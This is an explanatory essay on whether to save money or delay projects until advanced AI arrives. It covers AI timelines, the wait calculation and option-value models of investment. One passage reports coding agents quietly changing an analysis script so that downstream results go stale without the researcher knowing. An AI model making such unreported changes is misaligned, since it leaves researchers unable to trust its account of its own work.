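# Whether to save resources and delay projects until after AI arrives

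## What waiting for AI means and what the choice depends on

Waiting for AI means holding back money, labour or a project until AI can do much more than it can today. For example, a researcher with a coding project that would take two years with present tools may suspect that AI will soon write most of the code. A family has to decide how much to save without knowing whether AI will make savings very valuable or nearly pointless. A donor with a billion dollars can fund today's charities, or invest the money and give away a larger sum once software does the work that charities now struggle to hire people for.

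### What has to arrive

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The path from AGI to superintelligence may include an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise very fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI of this kind could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. The transition is the period from AI that replaces much skilled labour to a settled world with superintelligence.

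Postponing one's own projects until AI arrives is a different choice from postponing AI itself, which the philosopher Bostrom (2026) analyses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom does not define AGI and superintelligence precisely, since his argument does not depend on exact definitions, but someone who plans to wait for AI needs to be more specific. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that people who talk about AI timelines often mean different events: a system with some particular capability, an effect in the physical world, or the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The researcher is waiting for a narrow capability, because good coding AI would be enough even if AGI were decades away. The family is waiting for effects on wages, prices and returns, which may come years after the technology. A donor who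 hopes to influence how the transition goes has to act while human decisions can still change the outcome, whatever AI can do by then.

### Until AGI, during the transition, or after it

"Waiting for AI" can mean saving money until AGI exists, spending it during the transition, or keeping it until the transition is over. Arguments for one of these options often don't support another.

One reason to still have money when AI arrives is that it may provide cheap, capable labour. In Forethought's 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that AI which truly substitutes for human workers would remove the hiring bottleneck that makes organisations so hard to scale. They reject the idea that AGI is a hard deadline for spending, and argue for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion.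 They suggest that cognitive labour will be abundant in those years while large institutions are slow to adapt, so those who act quickly can find bargains.

Little of that carries over to a settled world with superintelligence. The bargains depend on other people being slow, and they eventually catch up. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the explosion to bring consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, so a donor who arrives afterwards will find many of them already made. Mowshowitz uses this point against all late giving. In a passage that a reader posted under Carol N's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), he writes that by then either humanity has lost, or funding is abundant and "the points of highest leverage will be gone". Leverage here means how much a unit of money or work changes the outcome at a given moment. His objection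 applies directly to a plan to give after the transition, but it applies to a plan to give during the transition only if the best opportunities close early. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a later episode, accordingly treats buying AI labour during the explosion and using money after superintelligence as separate topics.

A family saves largely to live on the money later, so the world after the transition matters a great deal to it. A researcher gains almost nothing from waiting until then, because someone will probably have used AI to do the project already.

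### The basic comparison

Suppose that one unit of a resource, a dollar or an hour, does an amount of good v0 if its owner uses it now. If the owner holds it back, it grows by a factor G. With probability p the owner can still use it as intended when the time comes, and each unit then does an amount of good v1. Waiting wins if

p × G × v1 > v0

With G = 10 and p = 0.5, the left side is 5 × v1, so waiting breaks even if each later unit does a fifth as much good as a present one. MacAskill and Davidson think that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investment returns of plausibly 10 to 100 times. At 100 times, with p still at 0.5, each later unit needs to do only a fiftieth as much good. If a resource does not grow, each later unit has to do twice as much good to make up for a 50% chance of losing it.

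The most important factors differ among the three cases. An hour of work can't be saved to earn interest, so for the researcher G is about 1 and the choice depends mainly on v1, how much more an hour achieves with better tools. For the family, G is the return on savings and v1 is the benefit of an extra dollar in a world that may be far richer, where the dollar might add little. In both cases p covers misfortunes such as illness, a lost job or a confiscated account. For a donor, p also includes value drift, a change in a person's or institution's aims during the years of waiting. As one remedy, MacAskill and Davidson discuss irrevocably handing the fund to an independent foundation bound by a constitution.

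For donors, the sharpest disagreement is over v1. Carol N, writing for the charity-funding platform Manifund, imagines a donor who could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding. The donor waits instead, and the $1 billion grows to $10 billion. But other donors also hold AI stocks, and the $100 billion a year they were going to give has grown to $1 trillion a year. The donor's share has fallen from a half to about 1%. If good done is proportional to share of funding, which Carol N offers only as a simple model, each later dollar does 1/500 as much good as a present one, too little for tenfold growth to make up the difference. The growth doesn't raise the donor's share in this example, because everyone's money grew by the same factor.

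Carol N also argues that giving now helps start organisations and teaches donors what works, both of which take calendar time. These benefits belong in v0 even if they appear only years later, because leaving them out makes waiting look better than it is.

The comparison between spending now and waiting applies to the next unit of resources, not to the whole sum. A donor's best opportunities today may beat anything the same money could do later, while the thousandth-best does not. In that case, it makes sense to fund the good ones and hold the rest. Disagreements about donors are mostly about how much to give now and how much to hold. According to Carol N, a draft by MacAskill suggests that a large donor might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and Manifund's answer is 30–50%.

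Multiplying an average p by an average G and an average v1 can also mislead, because the factors are correlated. AI investments grow sharply in the same scenarios in which AI advances quickly, and an extra dollar may do little good in those scenarios. Suppose a boom and a stall are equally likely. In the boom, money grows 19-fold and each later dollar does a twentieth as much good as one today. In the stall, money doesn't grow and a later dollar does as much good as one today. Average growth is tenfold and the average later dollar does a little over half as much good as a present one, so with p at 1 the averages multiply to more than 5, which seems to favor waiting overwhelmingly. But held money does 0.95 times as much good as money spent today in the boom and exactly as much in the stall, so waiting is slightly worse on average. A more careful calculation makes the comparison within each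 scenario and then averages the results. It still omits option value, the extra worth of being able to decide later, when one knows more.

### How soon

The choice has become pressing because AI is improving quickly and some forecasters now expect the decisive steps within a year or so. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the pace with a measure called the time horizon. It times skilled professionals on software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agents' success to the time the professionals needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that agents succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put it at around 50 minutes for the best models of the time, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's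 Mythos model to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities that bear on AI research as improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

A two-year project is roughly 4,000 working hours. Suppose, for illustration, that the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months. It would reach about 4,000 hours after eight doublings, which take two years and eight months. If it doubled every eight months instead, this would take twice as long. These estimates may be too late, because most two-year projects break up into shorter pieces, which AI can take over much earlier. They may also be too early, because METR warns that its tasks are cleaner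 than real work. The tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times are those of a newcomer to the project. AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and horizons differ greatly between fields.

The gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in the workplace may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The researcher's project is probably messy, so the internal figures are the better guide to what AI can take over today.

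The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, drew the much more dramatic conclusion from the autumn's evidence that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). This milestone is reached, roughly, when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. The update gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, the group's most bullish forecaster gave only even odds that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

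Lifland and colleagues' biggest single reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues also tried several other extrapolations, including trends in research judgement and in the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated. Most of these gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Mowshowitz thinks the direction is right but the confidence is too high. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%.

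The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey of a standing panel in April and May 2026, gives much later dates. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, while superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, said 2047. Allowing for the chance that it doesn't happen, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

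Timing explains some of this gap, since the panel answered months before METR's report on Anthropic. Different definitions do not explain it, because AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is, if anything, a higher standard of skill than the panel's. The panel's forecast has also been too slow on the nearest question that anyone can check. Its median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open. That is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but a weaker reason to replace them with 2027, because the benchmark covers software and the panel's definition covers all desk jobs.

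The case for waiting depends heavily on when AI arrives. Suppose that each year brings a 5% chance that the plan falls through. The probability p that it survives is 0.90 over two years, so a resource that does not grow must do 1.1 times as much good later for waiting to break even. Over the 24 years to 2050, p falls to 0.29 and the resource must do 3.4 times as much good. Invested money has longer to compound over the longer wait, but the researcher's unworked hours do not compound. Mowshowitz says that a plan is bad if it depends on having time beyond 2027, or if it fails without a fallback when the crucial events come later. For a person holding back a project, the fallback can be a date on which to stop waiting and begin.

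## When a project started later finishes sooner

Anyone who delays a project has to decide when to start it. In some cases they can use the wait calculation, which compares when a project would finish if started now with when it would finish if started later with better tools. People used this calculation for starships and large computations long before anyone applied it to AI.

### From starships to computers

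Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, recalls van Vogt's 1944 short story "Far Centaurus", in which a crew travels for 500 years to Alpha Centauri and finds that people who left later, in faster ships, have already colonised it. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this problem an incentive trap. Voyagers who expect a faster ship to overtake them have a reason to stay at home, so a civilisation may put off exploring for a very long time. But Kennedy showed that if ships' speed grows steadily, one departure date gives the earliest arrival. For Barnard's Star, six light years away, he puts that date about 635 years in the future, with a journey of 145 years (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap*, 2020).

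In 1999 five astronomers at the University of Arizona, including Gottbrath and Bailin, applied similar reasoning to computing, half as a joke. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* starts from Moore's law, stated as a doubling every 18 months of the computing power available at a given price. A scientist with a fixed budget and a very long calculation can buy a computer today, or wait and buy a faster one. The astronomers found that any calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's machine finishes earliest if it starts at once, and that a longer one should wait. A calculation of 41.2 months, for example, should start after a year. It then runs for 26 months and finishes about three months earlier than if it had started immediately.

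Despite the jokes, other astronomers used the result. *Computational Asteroseismology* repeats the 26-month limit and describes how quickly the project's equipment became outdated. Soon after the team finished building a specialised parallel computer, processor speeds had quadrupled, and a new machine with only 16 processors could have matched it.

### Deriving the best delay

Suppose a job takes W years at today's speed, speed doubles every T years, and the job runs throughout at the speed available on the day it starts. A job that starts after t years then takes W × 2^(−t/T) years, so it finishes at

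F(t) = t + W × 2^(−t/T)

Each extra year of waiting adds a year to the first term. It also shortens the job, at a rate of (W × ln 2 / T) × 2^(−t/T) years per year. Waiting pays while this saving is greater than one, and the best moment to start is when it has fallen to exactly one. Solving for t gives

best delay = T × log2(W × ln 2 / T)

Delaying a job makes it finish sooner only if W is greater than T / ln 2, or about 1.44 × T. Shorter jobs finish soonest if they start immediately.

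If a project would take three years with today's tools, and tools double in speed every year, the best delay is about 1.06 years. The work then takes 1.44 years, so the project finishes after 2.5 years instead of three. The exact start date matters little, because a six-month delay captures three quarters of the gain.

A bigger job calls for a longer wait, but if it starts at its best date, the work itself always takes 1.44 × T. When T is 18 months, the work takes 26 months, which matches the astronomers' figure. The formula also fits Kennedy's figures. In *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, an early 2024 essay in One Useful Thing, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick says today's rockets would need about 12,000 years to reach Barnard's Star. If speed doubles every century, as Heller says Kennedy assumed, the formula gives a wait of 638 years and a journey of 144.

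The answer depends heavily on T. Heller looked at speed records from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 probe and found that speed doubled every 15 years. At that rate, a journey that would take a century today should start in 33 years, and any journey that would take less than about 22 years should start now. If the doubling time is six months, the best delay lets the three-year project finish 1.75 years from now. If the doubling time is two years, the best delay saves less than a day.

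### What happens when the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that better tools speed up the whole job, that nobody can change tools after starting, and that progress continues. The table shows what happens to the three-year project when one of these assumptions fails. All figures are in years, and "work" is the time spent on the project.

| Case | Start now: finish | Start now: work | Wait 1.06 years: finish | Wait 1.06 years: work |
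|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Tools speed up only half the work | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| The project can adopt new tools midway | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Tools stop improving today | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Most research includes work that faster software barely speeds up, such as growing cells, interviewing people or waiting for an ethics committee. Only the part that tools can speed up belongs in the formula for the delay. If that part takes up half of the three-year project, it is 1.5 years long, just above the 1.44-year threshold. The best delay then falls from more than a year to about three weeks, and waiting that long brings the finish forward by less than half a day.

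A starship's passengers can't fit a new engine on the way, but a research team can usually switch to a new AI model in an afternoon. A reader of Mollick's essay made this point: a project already under way can adopt each new model, and brings to it the team's understanding of the problem, its datasets and its tests. In that case the project speeds up as the tools do, and it finishes after

T × log2(1 + W × ln 2 / T)

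For the three-year project this is 1.62 years. Any delay makes the project finish later, but waiting still saves work because the team skips the months when its tools are slowest. Waiting reduces the work from 1.6 years to 1.0.

Progress may also stop. *Simulations* (2012), which includes the same calculation under the heading "When not to compute", warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If tools stop improving on the day the wait begins, the researcher loses the full 1.06 years. If they improve as expected, the project finishes half a year sooner. If these are the only two outcomes and the researcher can't change course, waiting makes the expected finish earlier only if the chance of continued progress is above about two thirds.

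### How long an AI training run should last

AI developers face a version of this problem when they train a large model, because a training run can take months and is awkward to change once begun. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) imagine a developer with a deadline and a fixed budget. Buying hardware earlier allows a longer run, but buying later gets faster chips for the same money. The developer completes the most computation by the deadline if the run lasts 1/g years, where g is the continuous yearly growth rate of computing power per dollar. This is the same result as the 1.44 × T in the wait calculation, written in terms of g.

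With hardware progress alone, the longest sensible training run is 3.6 years. Better algorithms cut this to 1.2 years, and growing budgets cut it to 6.5 months. If the developer can add new chips during the run as its budget grows, there is less reason to delay, and the limit rises to 10.2 months. It stays below 3.6 years because the training method may be largely fixed from the start even when the chips change. In a 2025 update, the research group Epoch AI assumed faster algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, and estimated the limit from hardware and software progress at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. The length of actual runs was growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year and would reach that limit around 2027.

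*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a 2023 test of the model on 95 training runs, suggests that developers don't plan this way. The average run used chips about 2.5 years out of date, which roughly doubled the cost of computation. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that progress was too hard to predict to time a run around it. Still, the longest run in the data lasted six months, which is within all but the shortest of the model's limits. In a later reply, Epoch AI accepted that developers mostly weigh a better model against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late, but defended the limit as an upper bound.

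Outside AI companies too, the result seems best used as a limit on how long to commit to a method that can't change midway. For somebody whose tools double in speed every year, that limit is about 17 months. The result is a poor guide to the exact day to start.

### How much AI speeds up research

A researcher needs a value for T to apply this, and the time horizons in the previous section do not provide one. A horizon can double while the researcher's workweek hardly changes, for instance because somebody still has to check the output.

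The evidence for fast progress is strongest in engineering. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* asked researchers what would drive automation over the following five years, and all of them named engineering tasks such as coding and debugging. They said forming hypotheses and planning were vital but took a fairly small part of a project's time, so speeding up engineering would shorten projects a great deal. Willison (2026), a programmer, described the models of November 2025 as an inflection point, able to solve many harder coding problems that earlier models could not. By May 2026, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded in *Import AI 455* from a large collection of benchmarks that everything was in place to automate the engineering side of AI development. He is less certain about original ideas, but thinks models may be able to supply them if scaling trends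 continue.

Faster coding does not shorten a project by the same factor. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined 18 real tasks from two large open-source code collections. Early-2025 agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily use as it stood, because it lacked tests, was poorly formatted or was of low general quality. Those agents are long out of date, but much better ones still have a similar problem. The astronomer Barnes (2026) reports in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* that agents can write thousands of lines of working code in minutes, while a scientist may need days or weeks to become convinced that the code is right. One reason, Barnes says, is that an agent may quietly change a script in the second step of an analysis, which leaves the result of the eighth step out of date without the researcher knowing.

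This weakens the case for waiting. Once coding takes minutes, faster coding can save only minutes more. A researcher in that position should wait only for tools that speed up the checking. Such tools may well come. Barnes suggests that agents can help write tests that break the code on purpose, to see whether the other tests detect the fault. The human bottleneck is already smaller where a program can check the answer, as it can with a formal proof.

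METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic is the closest thing to a measured speed-up for a whole research organisation. It covers ideas, experiments and computing as well as code, so it is a better guide to project speed than any coding benchmark. But Anthropic is a leading AI developer, and other fields may lag. *Will we get automated alignment research* forecasts that most research on making AI more capable will become ten times faster before AI safety research does, because capabilities research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights.

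Tools may not improve by smooth doubling. Suppose they stay as they are for two years, and then AI arrives that does everything in the three-year project ten times as fast. A researcher who waits for the AI finishes after 2.3 years. One who starts now has a year of work left when the AI arrives, hands it over, and finishes after 2.1 years. Starting now takes 1.8 more years of work and brings the result forward by about ten weeks. If the AI takes five years to arrive, the researcher who starts now finishes after three years and the one who waits finishes after 5.3.

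### Saving effort instead of time

When a team can upgrade its tools, the usual reason to wait is to save effort. Saving effort and finishing sooner can require opposite decisions. At the start of 2025, one AI safety researcher proposed planning as though the coding time for a project halves every year, and beginning a substantial technical project only with a clear reason not to do it in two years for a quarter of the engineering time. Under the wait calculation, a project that needs a year of coding and little else should start now, because a year is below the 1.44-year threshold. Waiting two years saves nine months of work but delays the result by 15 months. Whether this is a good trade depends on what the researcher could do with the nine months and whether anyone needs the result before then.

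The same researcher reviewed the papers they had worked on in 2024 and judged half of them mistimed, although some had already attracted many citations. One was a study of attacks and defences whose findings depended on the particular models tested, which were soon obsolete. The same study in 2026 would have taken less effort and revealed more about current systems. This is one person's judgement in hindsight, and it deliberately sets aside competition, although another group independently did a large part of one of the papers and published it a week later.

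The audit also points to work that should not wait. Research meant to influence policy or start a new research agenda needs time to spread from person to person, and better coding tools don't shorten that time much. Writing the papers had also made the researcher better at research.

Mollick gives two similar examples from his own work. He and the game designer Justin Gary built a board game that helped teams come up with new ideas by leading them through a series of steps, and they were planning an improved version when GPT-4 appeared. Mollick then set up a chatbot that goes through the steps alone and produces a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes. He had also spent nearly a decade building teaching simulations and the software to make them, and a written prompt can now replace much of that work. "We could have waited," he says of both projects. But people learned from the games in the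 meantime, and he says he could not have designed the AI versions without the years he spent on the earlier ones.

Delaying a project sometimes does no harm. *Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision* considers research whose results nobody can use for a long time. Its example is a five-year study of how best to exploit the natural resources of Uranus. Suppose a powerful research tool arrives in A years, the study takes D years with it, and people can first use the findings in U years. If A + D is less than U, the study can wait for the tool and still be ready in time. This condition is hard to apply in practice because results are often useful earlier than expected, if only to other researchers.

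Most researchers have more than one project, so delaying one rarely leaves them idle. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?*, a 2025 comment on AI safety research, suggests writing a detailed proposal for any engineering-heavy project that would take six months to a year, then putting it aside and working on other things. It compares finishing one big project in seven months with finishing ten small projects in six months and then the big one two months later, at eight months. The second plan delays the big project by one month and produces ten extra results.

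These figures assume that the tools become about 3.5 times as fast in six months. If coding time halves only once a year, the big project still needs almost five months and finishes after 11. Even at that slower rate, it helps to start with the work that better tools won't speed up. Suppose a project needs six months of interviews and, at today's speed, six months of coding. Either can come first, and the coder can adopt new tools midway. If coding speed doubles every year and no one waits between tasks, the project takes about 11.1 months with the coding first and 9.8 with the interviews first.

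### Reasons to begin anyway

Someone who waits for AI to do the work also misses the practice. *Academia x Industry* (Lee, Zhang et al., 2026), a paper by chip designers at Meta and university researchers, argues that an engineer cannot judge an AI's design decision without ever having struggled with that decision. It reports that students and designers sometimes cannot explain why an AI-generated solution works. This is dangerous in chip design, because a mistake in a finished chip is far more expensive to fix than a bug in software. The paper's evidence is professional experience, not a controlled comparison, but it fits with what Barnes says about checking. If checking is the slow part, the skill to check becomes more valuable as AI improves.

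The argument supports doing some projects by hand, but not all. Lee and colleagues ask only that designers should have struggled with the main problems at least once. Mollick adds that a project done to learn needs a more experimental approach than one done for its result.

An early start can also show whether the project is worth finishing. In the first few weeks, the researcher may find that the data are unusable or that the question was badly put. Better tools would reveal this faster, but a researcher who waits for them may meanwhile plan other work around a bad idea. A short trial gives much of this information without the effort of the full project.

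*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that research that humans have no hope of finishing in time may still give AI a useful starting point, because people can direct AI better in fields they have already partly worked out. One commenter replies that short timelines probably still cut the value of such research by a factor of ten, since it takes time away from work with immediate uses. The commenter also worries that a flawed agenda could mislead later AI researchers. Both positions are compatible with the advice to write the proposal now and leave the engineering until later.

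People who wait also have to learn to use the new tools. If this takes three months in the original example, they lose half of the six-month gain. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that integration delays and other difficulties might halve the benefit of much faster AI to safety research. The paper therefore recommends building the infrastructure and gaining experience now, even for projects that should wait.

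Following the original formula can't lead to endless delay if tools improve at the expected rate, because once the best delay has passed, the formula gives a further delay of zero. If progress speeds up, the formula can give a further delay. Suppose the researcher with the three-year project reaches the starting date and finds that the doubling time has dropped from a year to six months. The formula now gives a further delay of six months, and waiting is right because the project will finish about 2.7 months sooner than if it started immediately.

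Waiting for a jump in capabilities is riskier than waiting for steady growth. Kennedy, quoted on the space-travel site Centauri Dreams, argues that voyagers should not delay in the hope of a breakthrough beyond the known growth rate, because overall growth comes from many sectors and a discovery in one of them is unlikely to change the total suddenly. People who expect AGI soon reject that premise, since AGI would speed up many sectors at once, and they may be right. But to someone who always expects AI to be two years away, waiting will look better every year than starting a three-year project. After three years, they will have nothing to show, though they could have finished the project if they had started immediately.

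## The value of keeping options open

The wait calculation is used only to decide when to start a project that is assumed to be worth doing. AI may also change whether the project is worth doing. A publisher that orders a custom translation system today may find in a year that a general-purpose model does the same job for almost nothing. Or cheap translation may open new markets, allowing the system to earn back its cost several times over. If the publisher waits, it can see which of these happens before it pays. This advantage is the option value of waiting.

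### Decisions that nobody can undo

Economists worked out the idea in the 1970s for decisions about land. A developer who leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it next year, but nobody can restore it after it is flooded. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about the future value of wild land is a reason to develop it more slowly, even for people who don't mind risk. Waiting has extra value because people may learn what the valley is worth before they decide. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and named it the irreversibility effect.

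McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, extended the argument to business investment. They began with a plan for a canal through Everglades National Park. If the government waits, it can still build the canal later, but once it builds, it can't restore the park's ecology. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin, which McDonald and Siegel calculated.

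An irreversible commitment is one whose cost can't be recovered if it proves mistaken. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains that such commitments are common in business. A steel plant can only make steel, so its owner can't sell it for much when demand for steel falls. Even computers and trucks, which many firms could use, resell for well below their purchase price. Firms also can't recover what they spend on hiring and training. The usual business-school rule tells firms to invest whenever the expected returns, discounted to today, at least match the cost. Pindyck argues that this rule is wrong for irreversible projects that a firm can delay, because investing uses up the option to wait, and the value of that option is part of the cost. He and Avinash Dixit published a standard textbook on the subject in 1994.

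### A worked example

Suppose a project costs 100 and is equally likely to be worth 180 or 60. Its average value is 120, so acting now is worth 20. After a year, the owner will know the true value and will go ahead only if it is 180. If money a year from now is worth 0.9 times as much as money today, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 80 = 36. The project looks profitable today, but the owner should still wait, because waiting avoids a loss of 40 in the bad case.

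This result depends on the project being hard to reverse as well as uncertain. If the owner could cancel a failed project for a full refund with interest, acting now would be worth 40, and there would be no reason to wait. A partial refund would also remove the reason to wait if it returned more than 92 of the 100 in today's money.

Waiting also has to bring information that could change the decision. An owner who learns nothing new in a year has only delayed a gain of 20, which reduces its value to 18. If the owner will learn whether the project is worth 180 or 110, the project should go ahead in either case, so acting now is worth 45 and waiting only 40.5.

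Waiting can be worthwhile even if the information might not arrive within the year, as long as the owner's chance of learning the answer each year is above one in nine, or about 11%. Someone who expects AGI to settle the question can compare this figure with forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave dates that imply a chance of less than 2% a year between now and 2039, which is far too low to justify waiting. Lifland and colleagues forecast at least a 35% chance before 2028, which is easily high enough.

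Waiting usually has drawbacks. If it means losing a first-year benefit of 25, that benefit raises the value of acting now from 20 to 45, above the 36 from waiting. Any first-year benefit above 16 makes acting now better. The opportunity may also close. Even without a first-year benefit, a 50% chance of it closing during the year cuts the value of waiting to 18, below the 20 from acting now. Acting now is better whenever that chance is above about 44%.

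The bad outcome matters much more to this choice than the good one. If the bad outcome is worth 10 less, the advantage of waiting over acting now rises by 5, but if the good outcome is worth 10 more, that advantage falls by 0.5, because the owner who waits receives the larger payoff a year late. If the good outcome is worth more than 500, the owner should act at once. So the prospect that AI will make a project worthless is a reason to wait, while the prospect that AI will make it far more valuable is a reason to wait only if starting later also makes the project cheaper or better, as it does in the wait calculation.

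### How large a margin to ask for

In the worked example all the news arrives on one day. McDonald and Siegel study a project whose value keeps changing, so that there is always something more to learn. Let V be the value today of everything the project will earn if the firm builds it now, and F the cost of building it. V grows by a on average each year and fluctuates around this trend with a yearly standard deviation of s. The discount rate is r. The firm should invest as soon as

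V / F = b / (b − 1)

where b is the positive solution of ½ × s² × b × (b − 1) + a × b = r.

With a discount rate of 2%, no average growth in V, and s² of 0.02 (V typically moves by about 14% a year), b is 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If the project would only break even today, the right to build it later is still worth 25 cents per dollar of cost, or 6.3 cents if V shrinks by 5% a year. In the published version of the paper, McDonald and Siegel (1986) again found that a firm should wait for benefits of twice the cost under reasonable assumptions.

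The margin shrinks quickly if the opportunity might disappear. McDonald and Siegel show that a yearly chance of losing it has the same effect as raising the discount rate by that amount. In the case above, a 5% chance each year lowers the required ratio from 2 to about 1.46, and a 20% chance lowers it to 1.24.

Pindyck's simplest example gives a similar margin. A factory makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50 with equal chance. If the factory costs $800 and the interest rate is 10%, building now is worth $300 after costs, but waiting a year is worth $386. If the factory costs less than $642, the firm should build now, because the income lost by waiting outweighs the chance to avoid building just before the price falls. The firm should therefore build at once only if the factory is worth at least about 1.7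 times its cost.

Uncertainty can have this effect on investment in AI itself. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, normally assumes a planner who knows exactly how much work a given amount of computing power will automate. When the planner is unsure, the best policy can be to invest more cautiously.

### Deploy, pilot or wait

A firm considering AI can often do something between committing and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI throughout a part of its business now, run a small pilot, or do nothing yet. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and he discloses that he may hold investments that the subject affects.

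In the model, a firm can deploy today, run a pilot, or wait until a second date. A firm that deploys today pays the full cost and starts earning, but its system may not be able to make full use of later AI. A firm that waits or runs a pilot earns nothing at first, but at the second date it sees how good AI has become and deploys only if doing so is profitable. The pilot costs something, but it makes the firm better at using AI.

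| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Tewari's example |
|---|---|---|
| m0 | Quality of AI today | 1 |
| M | Quality of AI at the second date, unknown today, with average μ | varies |
| k0 | The firm's ability to use AI, such as its data, skills and checks | 0.8 |
| A | Economic importance of the task | 1 |
| I | Cost of full deployment, which the firm can't recover | 2 |
| δ | Discount factor | 0.95 |
| d | Ability gained by deploying | 0.2 |
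| ℓ | Ability gained from a pilot | 0.4 |
| p | Cost of a pilot (here a sum of money, not a probability) | 0.12 |
| ρ | Share of later AI progress that a system deployed today can use | varies |

A firm with ability k that uses AI of quality m earns A × k × m in each period, before costs. The three choices are then worth

Deploy = A × k0 × m0 − I + δ × A × (k0 + d) × [m0 + ρ × (μ − m0)]

Wait = δ × the average of max(A × k0 × M − I, 0)

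Pilot = −p + δ × the average of max(A × (k0 + ℓ) × M − I, 0)

The "max" is there because a firm that has not yet deployed can still decide not to if AI disappoints. Waiting and piloting are therefore more valuable when the future quality of AI is more uncertain, even if its average quality stays the same. The value of deploying depends only on the average, so extra uncertainty does not change it.

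Faster AI progress has a less obvious effect. A uniform improvement in future AI makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying if

k0 × (the chance that A × k0 × M exceeds I) > ρ × (k0 + d)

The left side reflects what the improvement is worth to a firm that waits, which benefits only if it ends up deploying. The right side reflects what it is worth to a firm that has already deployed, which benefits only to the extent that its system can use the improvement. Better prospects for AI can be a reason to put off deploying it, which Tewari calls the AI waiting paradox.

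A pilot beats waiting if its cost p is no more than

δ × the average of [max(A × (k0 + ℓ) × M − I, 0) − max(A × k0 × M − I, 0)]

A pilot's option value is the amount that the ability gained from it adds to the later decision. A polished demonstration adds nothing if it teaches the firm nothing lasting. Tewari recommends pilots whose lessons will still apply after a change of AI model, such as how to measure output quality, which data the firm may lawfully use, and which exceptions need human judgement.

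A design that the firm can upgrade is the main argument for deploying early. If a firm can replace the underlying model without rebuilding everything around it, ρ is high and today's system keeps improving. Deploying is the best choice once ρ reaches

ρ* = (the better of Wait and Pilot − the value of Deploy at ρ = 0) / [δ × A × (k0 + d) × (μ − m0)]

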